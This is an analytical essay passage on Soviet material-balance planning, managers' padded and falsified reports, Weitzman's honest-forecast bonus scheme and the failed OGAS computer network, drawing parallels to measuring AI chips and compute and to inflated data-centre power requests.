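Manove and Weitzman stress that their rule is only a model of material balances. It assumes that the input coefficients are fixed and that every sector replies honestly, takes the same time to reply and can meet any target it is given.

Planners in the 1930s often had no reliable coefficients to hold fixed. Gregory and Harrison report that supply agencies made their first allocations before anyone had compiled norms for materials. One supply official described giving 100 units to one branch and 90 to another, then swapping the amounts in the next quarter to see what happened. "We do this on the basis of feel," the official said. This was also a kind of repeated correction, but the planners found out what a branch needed by giving it too little.

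Replies were also unreliable. The minister of heavy industry once asked how enterprises had met their production plans in full with only half the supplies they had requested. They had most likely asked for far more than they needed, though some may also have got materials through unofficial deals, which Gregory and Harrison found were common.

Suppose the producers of fuel and metal in the model both pad their stated needs by 10 percent, so that the coefficients become 0.33 and 0.44. The targets still converge almost as quickly as before, but to 97.1 and 142.7 instead of 90.9 and 136.4. Each sector ends up with about 4 million tons of the other's product that it doesn't need. The planners get no sign that anything is wrong, because convergence shows only that the replies are consistent with one another, not that they are true.

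Unequal delays do less damage. If every sector eventually replies and nothing else changes, the targets still reach the right values, only later. In the Soviet Union, that could be after production had started. Markevich and Gregory studied the files of Gump, the heavy industry ministry's metals administration. Targets for pig iron and steel came early, but those for rolled steel took much longer because the supply departments first had to estimate demand for special types. Gump's factories were often still waiting for final annual targets in February or March. In 1937, most of their plans for that year received final approval only in August or September.

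Limits on capacity are a bigger problem for the model. Suppose the fuel producers can make at most 85. The formula would still set their target at 90.9. For final users to get their full 100 of metal, the metalworks must make 134, which uses 40.2 of fuel and leaves final users only 44.8 instead of 50. Planners must either accept that shortfall or cut metal deliveries, but the model can't make this choice because it holds final demand fixed. Gosplan usually ran into such limits early and spent much of its time deciding whose requests to trim.

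The exact number of rounds is hard to determine. Markevich and Gregory found two passes inside the ministries of the 1930s. The minister's board issued preliminary tasks, heard back from the administrations under it, and assigned a second set of draft tasks. It then left the rest to its planning department without approving a final version. Kushnirsky's count for the 1970s is roughly the same.

Planners did not need a perfect balance if they had stocks to cover the remaining errors. Weitzman's *Material Balances Under Uncertainty* develops a related model that includes material reserves and the cost of incorrect plans. With large reserves, it can make sense to stop correcting the plan early, because another round of paperwork may cost more than the shortages it would prevent.

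### Corrections during the year

Manove and Weitzman note that the rounds of correction could happen on paper before production or while factories are already working. The Soviet Union did some of both. Factories worked mainly from quarterly plans, and Markevich and Gregory found that any superior office could change these at almost any moment. In December 1946 the aviation minister complained that work on a quarterly plan began 45 days before the quarter, but approval came only halfway through it. Another minister said the industry ran mostly on supplementary decrees.

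Factories worked without a final plan by negotiating "advance loadings" with Gump's representatives, which were provisional agreements on each factory's yearly output and product mix. One steel trust refused to sign supply contracts until it had received them. But because the agreements were provisional, they gave factories little protection when a superior wanted more output.

Stalin defended the constant changes by describing a plan as something "approved as a first approximation" that experience would improve. His description resembles the model, in which each round brings the targets closer to a solution, and some changes did work that way. In July 1937, for example, Gump asked to move pig iron targets among three factories without changing the total, which would have left the balance intact. Many other changes had nothing to do with the balances. In the same month, the director of the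 Makeevka steelworks protested that Gump had changed the plant's mix of rolled steel for reasons unrelated to the metals balance. Gump had also raised another factory's quarterly target for marketed output by 30 percent halfway through the quarter. In the model, a higher target for one sector leads to larger orders to its suppliers in the next round, but with half the quarter gone there was little time for that.

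The Politburo could disrupt a whole plan by itself. Early in 1933 it tripled the number of vehicles allotted to the Kazakh party committee, which was collecting emergency grain supplies, and sent 90 percent of cars to the offices that supervised farms. These decisions largely overrode the quarter's distribution plan for vehicles, which the government had already approved.

In principle, corrections during the year could still have made the economy work better than its plans. Powell (1977), in *Plan execution and the workability of soviet planning*, gave a theoretical argument for this. As Markevich and Gregory summarise it, officials could respond sensibly to signs of scarcity other than prices, such as complaints from factories that had run short. This is plausible and may help explain why an economy with such poor plans kept going. But Markevich and Gregory object that officials had very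 little time and might act for political reasons, and that an aggressive minister could exaggerate a shortage.

The evidence mostly supports the objection. In 1935 officials in the Gorky region asked to cut their timber target from 25 to 23 million cubic metres. A special commission that included the chairman of Gosplan and the timber minister met in Moscow and refused the cut, but gave the region 50 more tractors. Factories and regions sent in thousands of petitions every quarter, so very few could get this much attention. Gregory and Harrison also describe a study of the motor vehicles that a Politburo commission handed out from a reserve fund in 1932 and 1933. Support from a political patron helped to explain which requests succeeded, while economic arguments, such as a note from Gosplan that the plan depended on the vehicles, did not. The reserve was separate from the main distribution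 of vehicles, so the result may not hold for ordinary supplies, but planners relied on reserves when a balance failed.

### What an account of AI chips would revise

Gosplan revised targets for goods that did not exist yet, and a factory could respond to a new target by making more. An account of AI chips would also go through rounds of correction, but the number of chips in a country on 31 December is fixed before anyone collects the reports, so the accountants could only revise their estimate of it.

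Suppose chipmakers' sales records imply 100,000 chips in a country, while data-centre owners report 88,000. In the first round of inquiries, the accountants learn that 5,000 chips were still in transit and that one owner forgot a site with 4,000. These corrections bring the figures to 95,000 and 92,000 and cut the gap from 12,000 to 3,000. In the second round, they find that two owners both counted the same 2,000 chips. The owners' total drops to 90,000 and the gap widens to 5,000, even though the account is now more accurate.

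These corrections aren't calculated from a table of coefficients, so the proof that errors shrink in every productive economy doesn't apply to them. Another round helps only if it brings in new evidence. The two sides could close the gap by splitting the original difference and agreeing on 94,000, but they would learn nothing about the chips.

The correction rule would fit a forecast of future chip production better. More chips require more memory, more factory equipment and more electricity, and each supplier could work out its own needs from the orders it received. Capability would be much harder to include as one more product, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps changing.

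Over-reporting would affect both uses, and so would under-reporting. If a smuggler's 3,000 chips are missing from both the sales records and the owners' reports, the two totals can match after any number of rounds of correction and still be 3,000 too low.

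## Why Soviet reports were biased, and whether AI developers' reports would be

Soviet factories usually exaggerated the materials they needed and understated what they could produce. The bonus system encouraged both. Harrison (2010) recounts in *Forging Success* that a factory director who missed the monthly output plan by one percentage point could lose a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary. Beating the plan also paid, but it tended to bring a higher target the next time. Directors were therefore safest with an easy target and more than enough materials.

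### Padded orders and hidden capacity

Supply officials cut factories' requests because they assumed the requests were padded. Suppose a factory needs 100 tons of steel and officials cut every request by 20 percent. If the factory honestly requests 100 tons, it gets only 80, so it requests 125 to get what it needs. Once most factories ask for 125, the officials run short of steel and start cutting by 40 percent, so the factories ask for 167. A factory that went back to requesting 100 tons would now get 60.

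Susan Linz also writes in *Material Balances* that managers knew their targets would be high, so they over-ordered inputs and under-reported capacity when the planners asked for details. In archives from the 1930s, Markevich and Gregory found that when the heavy industry ministry began making motor vehicles, it asked to keep almost the whole year's output for itself. In December 1937 the head of the ministry's supply department complained that the department "cannot really check orders", which it needed to do to defeat "greedy opportunists".

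Factories hid capacity because planners based each new target on the previous year's output, so a good year brought a higher target. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose a factory can make 110 tractors, its target is 100, and planners set the next target 3 percent above whatever it makes. If it makes 110, it gets a one-time reward for the extra tractors, but its next target is 113, which it can't reach. If it makes 101, it still earns the bonus for meeting the plan, and its next target is 104, which it can easily meet. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, treats this as a problem over many periods, in which managers weigh a reward now against harder targets later. In an earlier paper, *The new Soviet incentive model*, Weitzman noted that an impossible target might tempt an enterprise to fail badly so that planners would start from a lower figure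 next time.

False reports provide some evidence that managers thought this way. Harrison found 16 cases in which party files recorded the percentage of the plan a dishonest manager claimed to have fulfilled. No claim was below 100 percent, and the median was 100.9 percent. These managers were already inventing output and could have collected larger bonuses by claiming 120 percent. They probably feared that a larger claim would raise their next target, although a modest lie was also less likely to attract attention.

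Factories also asked openly for lower targets. In 1937 one metalworks cited an accident at a blast furnace and another cited renovations. Gump, the ministry's metals administration, often refused, and it ordered the Petrovsky works to postpone a furnace repair and meet its full target for tinplate. Some of the excuses may well have been true, but officials who had heard many invented ones could not easily tell which. Ministries similarly tried to keep the plans of individual enterprises from Gosplan, and even argued that giving planners basic information would threaten national security.

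### Hoards and badly chosen units

Late deliveries gave managers a reason to keep spare materials, machines and workers. They had to hide these reserves, or planners would have put them to use. A textile factory near Vladimir met its 1952 plan with machines that the plan did not include. In 1958 a cotton farm in Uzbekistan planted land it had not declared, which made its yield per hectare look higher than it was. Harrison found only five such cases in the party files and suggests that few came to light because hidden reserves usually worked. In all five, an insider had reported the manager for other abuses as well.

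Hidden reserves made material balances overstate how much material factories used. If a factory received 100 tons of steel, used 90 and hid 10, the planners' figures showed all 100 as used. The balances could then show a national shortage while thousands of factories held small stocks, and the shortage encouraged them to hold more.

Accurate reports could mislead too, because managers concentrated on whatever unit the planners had chosen. Before 1965, industry's main target was the gross value of output, which included unfinished goods. According to Kushnirsky, managers underestimated the volume of unfinished goods in their plans and overestimated it in the final accounts. The 1965 reform replaced this target with sales revenue. Factories then favoured products that contained expensive materials and bought-in parts, since these raised revenue without much extra work. A factory could beat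 its rouble target while making fewer goods than planned. When energy producers were at risk of missing a sales target at the end of the year, they pressed customers to take as much energy as possible. The planners abolished the revenue target for electricity and gas in 1974 and 1975.

A later correction penalised factories for broken delivery contracts. Suppose a factory planned sales of 100, delivered 10 too much under some contracts and 8 too little under others. Its revenue was 102, but planners credited it with only 92, so the factory could not use the surplus to hide the shortfall. This rule reduced bonus funds by 128 million roubles in 1979 but had little effect on deliveries. Plans, prices and delivery terms changed so often that officials struggled to identify real violations. Kushnirsky observed more generally that when bonuses depended more on one indicator, the others got worse.

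### False returns

Some reports included fictional goods, which Russians called *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison studied 59 trials from a crackdown in 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that party investigators considered proven. The average fraud was 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party cases. But these figures come from only 10 trials and 29 party cases, and officials probably selected the more serious ones, so the averages are weak evidence about a typical factory. Emigrants interviewed by earlier researchers described small falsifications as common and large ones as rare and dangerous.

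On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its August plan in full. It didn't finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44 percent of that month's plan to complete, but it reported completing 100.3 percent. The regional party secretary knew and told the director to catch up quietly. The scheme probably came to light because the factory's workers, who knew the truth, began to grumble after it won third prize in a national competition.

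A buyer could normally expose a false delivery, so larger frauds needed accomplices. In 1958 officials in the Krasnyi Kholm district sent farm agents to buy dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms sold them to the state as their own, so the same butter counted twice. The operation added 1.5 tons towards a target of 38.4 tons. In 1960 Ukrainian officials gave farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms would ship in the spring. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms bought them back on paper at the retail price. They lost 720,000 roubles, but both the farms and the state buyer could show that they had met their plans. Double entry could not expose this, because the same group had arranged the seller's and the buyer's figures.

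The largest known fraud began after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised to match American meat consumption per head by 1965. Aleksei Larionov, the party secretary of Riazan province, pledged enormous increases, and other regions copied him. They slaughtered huge numbers of livestock, counted the same meat repeatedly as it moved between provinces, and reported future deliveries as already made. The provinces couldn't all cover their shortfalls by buying meat from one another. The scandal broke in January 1961, and Larionov committed suicide.

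Punishment was usually light, except during crackdowns, when it was severe. Four out of five proven party cases ended in reassignment or something milder. Local party leaders often protected managers because the leaders needed good results to report to their own superiors. Harrison adds that experienced managers were scarce, and that the leadership could find it easier to tolerate a lie than to admit that a plan had been impossible.

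### How far economists could trust the figures

Western economists had to estimate Soviet growth from these reports. In the 1950s Alec Nove defended the practice with an argument that became known as the law of equal cheating. Suppose true output rises from 100 to 110 and managers exaggerate by 5 percent in both years. Reported output rises from 105 to 115.5, which overstates the level but gives the correct growth rate of 10 percent. If the exaggeration rises to 8 percent in the second year, reported growth is about 13 percent.

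Harrison's evidence contradicts the law for individual years. Fraud in the party files came in waves, with peaks during the war, in 1952 and in 1960, and the frauds grew larger as they became more frequent. But Harrison still thinks fraud is unlikely to have biased long-run growth rates. Many schemes only counted the following month's output early, and officials were supposed to subtract the frauds they discovered. The published figures for meat were even slightly lower in 1960 and 1961 than in 1959, so they don't simply reproduce the claims made in the Riazan campaign. Figures for single years remain doubtful because the government never revised published statistics.

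Something similar may be true of AI compute. If developers exaggerated by a steady amount, their reports could still show how fast compute was growing. But a new law or compute cap would change what they gained by exaggerating, so the figures from before and after it would not be comparable.

### A bonus for honest forecasts

Soviet planners understood much of this. In 1971 they began to introduce a bonus formula that was supposed to make honest forecasts the most profitable ones. Planners first gave an enterprise a tentative target, t, and a tentative bonus, B. The enterprise could then choose its own target, p, and its bonus depended on both this promise and its actual output, y:

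bonus = B + β(p − t) + α(y − p), if output exceeds the promise

bonus = B + β(p − t) − γ(p − y), if output falls short of it

The formula encourages honesty if α is smaller than β and β is smaller than γ. Soviet guidelines required α to be at least 30 percent below β, and γ at least 30 percent above β.

For example, let an enterprise earn 0.4 for each unit it promises and 0.2 for each unit above the promise, and lose 0.6 for each unit it falls short. For simplicity, set the tentative target and bonus to zero. If the enterprise can make 100 units, its choices are:

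| Promise | Paid for the promise | Adjustment for the result | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32 | +4 | 36 |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 120 | 48 | −12 | 36 |

The enterprise earns 0.4 for each unit it promises and makes, but only 0.2 for a unit it makes without having promised it. If it promises a unit and doesn't make it, it gains 0.4 and then loses 0.6, a net loss of 0.2. It therefore earns the most by truthfully stating how much it will make.

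Weitzman showed that an enterprise unsure of its output should choose a target that it will reach with probability (γ − β)/(γ − α). With the figures above, this probability is one half. If planners raise the penalty from 0.6 to 1.0, it rises to 75 percent, and the enterprise will promise less. Planners might want such caution from a steelworks, because missing its target would stop production at many other factories.

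Weitzman called the scheme clever but reserved judgement until there was evidence from practice. The analysis assumes that the enterprise considers only the current period, and he acknowledged that the ratchet would remain a problem. Suppose planners set next year's tentative target equal to this year's output and pay 40 for reaching it. An enterprise that makes 100 units in both years earns 40 each year, 80 in total. If it makes only 80 in the first year, it earns 32, but in the second year it can promise 20 more than its tentative target and earn 48. It still earns 80 in total, while making 20 fewer units.

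The reform was supposed to limit this by fixing the targets and coefficients for five years at a time. But Kushnirsky reports that the rates for meeting the same target varied substantially over time. Grigoriadis says in a university lecture that the scheme did not work in practice because planners responded to a good result by raising the target.

Weitzman also assumed that the enterprise's inputs were fixed. Suppose instead that planners allot one ton of steel for each unit promised. Promising 120 units instead of 100 lowers the bonus from 40 to 36 but brings 20 extra tons of steel. A manager will exaggerate if the extra steel is worth more than 4, as it often would have been when a late delivery could cost the whole monthly bonus. Planners could have removed this incentive by charging for the steel, but they would have needed a price that reflected its scarcity.

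A bonus formula also determines how much each manager earns, which creates a further problem. Miller and Murrell show in *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations* that if planners care about the distribution of income as well as efficiency, they can no longer find an optimal formula. Soviet planners clearly cared about distribution. In the garment industry, the best enterprises were about four times as profitable as the worst, and the bonus rules of the late 1960s were meant to help unprofitable enterprises and restrain profitable ones.

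### Padded orders outside socialism

Private companies also pad their orders when a supplier rations scarce goods. Suppose a chipmaker has 90,000 chips and two customers who each need 60,000, and it divides the chips in proportion to their orders. If both customers are honest, each gets 45,000. If one orders 120,000, it gets 60,000 and the other only 30,000. The other customer will then order 120,000 as well, which brings both back to 45,000. The chipmaker now has orders for 240,000 chips, twice the real demand. Operations researchers call this shortage gaming. Customers benefit from it only if larger orders bring larger shares and they can cheaply cancel whatever they don't need.

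American electricity utilities have recently had this problem with data centres. The energy economist Severin Borenstein says developers routinely file duplicate connection requests with several utilities (*Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Flexential, a data-centre company, told the energy news site Latitude Media that it often negotiated with several power providers at once to see which request would succeed first. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that companies in Texas only had to fill in a form to join the queue, and that speculators joined without the financing or approvals to build anything.

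The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted requests totaling 1,066 gigawatts, which Techstrong IT puts at about 83 percent of the country's utility-scale generating capacity. Wood Mackenzie expects only about 298 gigawatts to reach a real grid commitment, according to *The Seventy Two Percent That Isn't There* (2026), from the podcast DX Today. *Phantom Data Centers Didn't Break the Power Grid*, a commentary in Power Magazine, reports that requests to one Houston utility rose from 1 to 25 gigawatts within 12 months.

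The 298 gigawatts are a forecast, and a project that loses its financing may have been sincere when it applied, so these figures don't measure dishonesty. Real demand is also growing quickly, and Broadband Breakfast concludes that it still exceeds what the grid can handle. But utilities can't easily tell which requests are serious. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, in *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), warned the regional grid operator PJM that requests far above earlier levels were entering its forecast. That forecast would influence capacity auctions and new transmission lines that cost customers billions of dollars.

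Utilities have some remedies that Soviet supply officials lacked. Texas now reviews projects in groups to separate mature proposals from speculative ones. Exelon, which owns utilities in the eastern United States, cut its queue by nearly 40 percent in July 2026, to about 11 gigawatts. Some utilities demand large payments and collateral in advance, which makes an empty promise costly, as the penalty in the Soviet bonus formula did. But this can also put smaller developers at a disadvantage, according to Techstrong IT. They may struggle to pay for the single site they need, and a rich company can still afford deposits on several sites it may never use.

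### What AI developers would gain by misreporting

Historians have compared Soviet reports with secret investigations, but outsiders have no comparable records on AI developers. The motives developers may have for misreporting compute are therefore inferred, partly from the Soviet cases and partly from the electricity queues.

| Use of the figure | Likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money from investors | Too high | More compute suggests better future models |
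| Attracting customers | Too high | Ample capacity suggests a reliable service |
| Discouraging rivals | Too high | Competitors may decide they can't catch up |
| Requesting chips, power or public compute | Too high | The supplier may grant only part of the request |
| Applying a legal threshold | Too low | A smaller figure may avoid legal duties |
| Enforcing a cap | Too low | A smaller figure leaves more room to grow |
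| Setting future quotas from past use | Too high | A larger starting figure brings a larger quota |

Secrecy is another reason to understate compute or give no figure at all. Utility Dive reports that data-centre developers conceal their plans from competitors and from residents who might object. A company could therefore request electricity in three places without publicly disclosing any of the requests.

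The claim that a report's bias depends on how others use it has several premises. One is that the developer knows more than the people who receive its figures. This premise seems safe for most compute figures, since outsiders can only guess how heavily a company uses its chips.

The developer must also want something that depends on the figure. The best evidence for this is that the same Soviet factory managers overstated their need for materials, so that they would get more steel, and understated their capacity, so that they would not get harder targets. A general habit of boasting or modesty would have pushed both figures in the same direction.

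The benefits of misreporting must also outweigh the risks. AI developers may differ most from Soviet factories here, since a company that lies to investors can face lawsuits, and outside checks could make lying to a government riskier too. Developers are therefore probably less likely to invent chips than Soviet producers were to invent output. But they can often mislead by choosing a definition. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips installed, uses 60,000 of them for training and has ordered another 50,000. It could truthfully tell investors that it has secured 150,000 chips and tell a regulator that it trains on 60,000. If an accountant added one company's secured chips to another's training chips, the total would measure neither quantity.

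If these premises hold, errors in a developer's report should favour the decision it prefers. An office with no power to reward, tax or restrict anyone would receive honest figures only while developers expected it to stay powerless. Soviet managers held back output because of targets that planners had not yet set, and a developer could likewise inflate its figures today if it expected a future cap to base each company's quota on its past use.

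Governments could reduce this bias by making developers give the same figure, under the same definition, to audiences with opposite interests. A company that reported less compute to stay below a legal threshold would then also look smaller to its investors. As in Weitzman's formula, a company would lose something by reporting either too much or too little. The two pressures would rarely balance exactly, and the rule would restrain a privately held company less, because it could show its investors the true figures in confidence.

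## OGAS: the proposed computer network and why it was not built

Gosplan received its figures through ministries that had reasons to distort them, and its staff had time for little more than one round of correction a year. From the late 1950s, Soviet computer scientists proposed to address both problems with a national computer network connecting factories and planners. They worked on the idea under several names until the 1980s. The government never built the full network, although it spent billions of roubles on thousands of separate computer systems, few of which could exchange data.

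### From Kitov's letter to the plan of 1964

The idea came from the armed forces, where computers already helped run air and missile defences. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a colonel specialising in military computing, wrote to Khrushchev about automating the management of the economy. Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* describes Kitov's proposal for underground computer centres that would process military information in wartime and work on economic problems in peacetime. The military did not want to combine military and economic work. In an abstract reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, the historian Benjamin Peters says Kitov was probably the first person anywhere to propose a national computer network for civilian use.

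In 1957, Khrushchev's government replaced the central industrial ministries with regional economic councils, which disrupted the links between factories in different regions and created a need for such a network. Kuteinikov (2011), in *The Project of an All-State Automated System for Managing the Soviet Economy*, a dissertation based on government archives, traces the project to this disruption. Under the plan, each region would have a computing centre, and the network would coordinate them.

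The party had also changed its mind about cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. In the early 1950s Soviet journalists denounced it as a pseudo-theory hostile to the people. By 1961 the party called it crucial to the construction of communism in its new programme (Gerovitch, 2015, *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*).

Viktor Glushkov became director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev in 1962. According to a passage by Peters in P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, he regarded the network as his life's work until his death in 1982. Official design work began with a decree of May 1963. According to Pivovarov's *From the History of the Creation of the Central Committee's Information and Computing Centre* (2023), Glushkov took charge of a working group in February 1964 and presented a first draft a few months later.

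The draft proposed a network with three levels. At the bottom, factories and other organisations would enter their figures at about 20,000 terminals. About 200 computing centres in large cities would process these figures, and a head centre in Moscow would use the results to draw up plans. All three levels would exchange information in real time over the existing telephone network, according to Bodrova and Kalinov (2024), in *On the Fate of Computer Manufacturing and the Creation of Automated Management Systems*.

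Glushkov's group wanted a new state committee to run the network and would have let ministries have their own systems only in exceptional cases. The head centre would serve the top of the government directly. Presumably the leaders could then have looked up a factory's figures without going through its ministry, and no ministry could have decided alone who saw its data. Glushkov may also have wanted an electronic currency, according to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*. With payments and deliveries on one network, planners could have compared the deliveries a factory reported receiving with its payments.

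The first version would have cost about 5 billion roubles. The scientists expected it to move up to a million people from bookkeeping, statistics, planning and supply offices into production. The agencies that would have to approve the plan ran many of these offices.

Mathematical economists had different priorities from Glushkov's. Nikolai Fedorenko, who directed the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, wrote a joint article with Glushkov in 1964, but Conyngham's *Technology and Decision Making* (1980) notes that their positions later clearly differed. Fedorenko's economists were less interested in the network than in what planners would calculate with it. They wanted to work out the best combination of outputs together with prices that reflected scarcity, which would have let enterprises make more of their own decisions. In a passage quoted in the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing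 in the Soviet Economy* (1987), Fedorenko also preferred to improve existing management step by step. Ministries could accept this more easily than Glushkov's plan because they would keep their place in the system.

### The decisions of 1965 and 1970

In July 1965 the Presidium of the Council of Ministers, a kind of inner cabinet, turned the plan down and sent it to the Central Statistical Administration and other agencies for reworking. Later that year the government abolished the regional councils and brought back the ministries. This removed the regional structure on which Glushkov's group had based the network.

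The agencies then redesigned the network to suit themselves. The Statistical Administration proposed to build it out of its own calculating stations, where staff processed punched cards for local enterprises. Gosplan proposed to put computers into all the ministries, which would have mechanised their work without creating a common system. In autumn 1966 the Statistical Administration's version was reviewed by a commission that answered to the chairman of its rival, Gosplan. Officials also dropped "Unified" from the project's original name, the Unified State Network of Computing Centres. The name OGAS came into use only in the early 1970s.

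While the agencies argued, a March 1966 decree made ministries responsible for creating and running computer systems in their own fields. By Pivovarov's count, the country had built 417 automated management systems and 716 computing centres by the end of 1970.

The American plan for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, helped revive interest in a national network. In April 1969 the party's Central Committee asked the agencies for proposals, and a commission under Vladimir Kirillin, the head of the State Committee for Science and Technology, took charge of the work. The date of the decision is slightly uncertain. According to CIRSD, Glushkov met the Politburo at the Kremlin on the morning of 1 October 1970, but Bodrova and Kalinov, who used declassified party files, date the decision to 30 September.

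The Politburo approved the commission's fairly modest proposals, creating a directorate for computing under Kirillin's committee and a research institute for problems of organisation and management. A decree of 8 October made this law and called for at least 1,600 new automated systems within five years. P2P Foundation describes the outcome as a denial of the funding the project needed, while Kuteinikov sees a return to the scientists' plan. Both are partly right. Glushkov and his colleagues could go on designing a national network, but construction of its shared centres did not start until the late 1970s, and until then the ministries kept building their own systems.

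The new institute and several agencies completed a draft design in December 1980, 17 years after the work began. To win the ministries' agreement, the designers had changed the plan a great deal:

| | Draft of 1964 | Compromise design |
|---|---|---|
| Local level | About 20,000 terminals | 22,500 centres for single organisations and 2,500 for groups of them |
| Regional level | About 200 centres | 200 shared centres |
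| Ministries' own systems | Only in exceptional cases | A normal part of the network |
| Purpose | A new way to manage the economy | A computing service for existing agencies |
| Estimated cost | 5 billion roubles | 40 billion roubles |

### What the network would have changed in the balances

No source explains in detail how OGAS would have changed a material balance, so the following is an inference from how the balances worked. OGAS would most clearly have saved time, though probably less than the speed of a computer suggests. Suppose a round of correction takes ten weeks: one to post the forms, three for Gosplan's arithmetic, and six for factories and ministries to work out their needs and argue about them. A network could cut the first four weeks to almost nothing but would not shorten the other six much. In 15 weeks, planners could then complete two and a half rounds instead of one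 and a half.

The extra round would have helped if factories had answered honestly. In Manove and Weitzman's simulation, a second round removed most of the imbalance left by the first.

Planners could also have kept more balances, such as a separate one for each thickness of sheet steel, which would have made deliveries in the wrong size less likely. But each new balance would have needed its own input coefficients, and Gosplan would have had to get many of them from the factories.

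Double entry could have exposed errors in reported deliveries. Suppose a steelworks reported shipping 1,000 tons to a tractor factory, which reported receiving 940. Under the paper system, the two reports went up through different ministries, and Gosplan saw them only after officials had added them to hundreds of others, so a 60-ton error in one direction could cancel one in the other. If both factories had entered each delivery at their own terminals, a computer could have matched the entries and found the 60-ton discrepancy within a day.

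Matching would have worked only if the tractor factory had weighed the steel itself instead of confirming the steelworks' figure. It also would not have exposed collusion such as the Ukrainian potato fraud of 1960. Data on electricity use or rail freight, which neither side controlled, would have been a better check.

OGAS would have left targets, bonuses and fixed prices as they were. A director who padded orders on paper would have had the same reason to type the inflated figures into a terminal. Kuteinikov likewise concludes that the system could have produced exact calculations but not enough incentive for factories to work efficiently. (Whether much greater computing power could have made central planning work is a separate dispute.)

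### Why the government did not build it

Historians disagree about who or what stopped OGAS. Kuteinikov could not get access to the best records, those of the highest party and government discussions, and therefore considers a full explanation of the 1965 refusal impossible for now. Any explanation also has to account for the fact that the ministries that supposedly resisted computerisation built thousands of computer systems.

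Peters blames unregulated competition and infighting over resources, among both state agencies and academics, for the failure to build OGAS. Bodrova and Kalinov report that Glushkov, in his recollections, named the Statistical Administration, Gosplan and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, as the main opponents. The rival plans of 1966 to 1969 are better evidence, because the agencies wrote them at the time and each plan favoured the agency that wrote it. According to the CIA study, other users thought the interests of Gosplan and the Statistical Administration were both too narrow to serve everyone.

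Glushkov's testimony needs more caution. *Memoires of Victor Glushkov* dates from January 1982, more than 11 years after the Politburo meeting, and Glushkov had lost the argument. He also believed that the CIA controlled some of the analysts whose reports had slowed the project. He may still be right about the role of Garbuzov, the finance minister, but the evidence for it is weaker than the story's popularity suggests.

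Rivalry explains why each agency wanted its own system better than it explains why the Politburo, which could overrule all of them, didn't settle the quarrel. One possible reason is that the party apparatus also wanted its own system. In January 1970, nearly nine months before the Politburo's decision on the national network, the Central Committee's Secretariat approved a computing centre for the Committee's own use, under strict secrecy. The centre would keep records on party members and officials, and receive economic data from the ministries' computing centres in set forms. Fedorenko had promised in an earlier proposal that such a system would prevent contradictions between data from different departments of the Central Committee. Pivovarov calls the centre a fragment of OGAS. The party leaders evidently wanted better information, but they could get some of it without forcing the ministries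 to share a network.

Gerovitch emphasises the ministries, which he compares to separate fiefdoms that guarded their information and their power to make decisions. On this view, they objected to outsiders having access, not to computers themselves. This explains better than any other account why they built systems that outsiders could not use. The economist Grigory Khanin, whom Kuteinikov cites, makes a related argument that scientists with access to the network could have discovered huge distortions in the country's economic statistics.

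Factory managers had similar worries. According to the CIA study, a computer system threatened their ability to control and manipulate information, and installing one could disrupt production and make them miss their plan targets. From 1981 to 1985, factories installed about 520 systems a year for controlling industrial processes but only about 180 for management. A management system might reveal a factory's hidden stocks to its ministry, which a computer regulating a furnace was unlikely to do. The difference in installations supports the argument but doesn't prove it, because it could also have a simpler cause, such as larger savings from process control.

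Another reason not to treat the separate systems as proof of secrecy is that the decree of 1966 had told the ministries to build systems for their own fields, and the decree of 1970 set a target for how many. Even ministers with nothing to hide would probably have built incompatible systems, because each ministry had a deadline for its own system and nothing to gain from spending time on the others.

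Economists who wanted more freedom for enterprises had a different reason to oppose OGAS: it might entrench central command. Gerovitch's 2008 article, as summarised in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, lists liberal economists among the groups that promoted, criticised and reshaped the proposals. Their fear was reasonable. Peters (2012) argues in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* that cybernetics began as a hope for reform and ended by reaffirming the party's centralised style of management.

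The timing gives this explanation some support for 1965. The government rejected Glushkov's plan in July and in September announced a reform that relied more on profits and sales. By 1970, however, the reform was fading, and Conyngham describes OGAS as its "evident alternative and successor". Feygin (2017), in *Reforming The Cold War State*, describes a conservative turn in economic policy under Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev. The liberal economists therefore had less influence when the Politburo limited itself to the smaller measures. They also would not have wanted the result, since ministry systems left the ministries in command.

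The last explanation is that the Soviet Union lacked the money and the machines. In 1967 it had 1,470 computers in operation, against more than 40,000 in the United States. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025), in *The Effectiveness of the USSR's State Scientific and Technical Policy*, report that American factories made 15,000 computers that year and Soviet factories 600. In February 1968 the Soviet leadership received a secret report forecasting that the gap in absolute numbers would keep growing until at least 1976. Yet in October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an assistant to President Kennedy, had warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole industries run by self-teaching computers.

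In September 1969 the minister for instrument-making complained about shortages of supplies as basic as magnetic tape and paper for punched cards. The government had promised his ministry an extra 68 million roubles to build computer factories in 1969 and 1970, but Gosplan had so far released 12 million.

These shortages would have delayed any national network, and Pivovarov counts weak hardware among the reasons the 1960s drafts failed. Poor equipment also favoured separate systems at first, because a ministry can do its accounts on a slow, unconnected computer, while a national network also needs reliable telephone lines and common software. But the shortages don't explain why the state kept paying for separate systems as equipment improved. If the figures in the CIA study are right and the spending planned for 1981 to 1985 took place, the state spent between 21 and 23 billion roubles on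 automated systems from 1966 to 1985. That is more than four times the first cost estimate for the whole network, although that estimate was probably too low.

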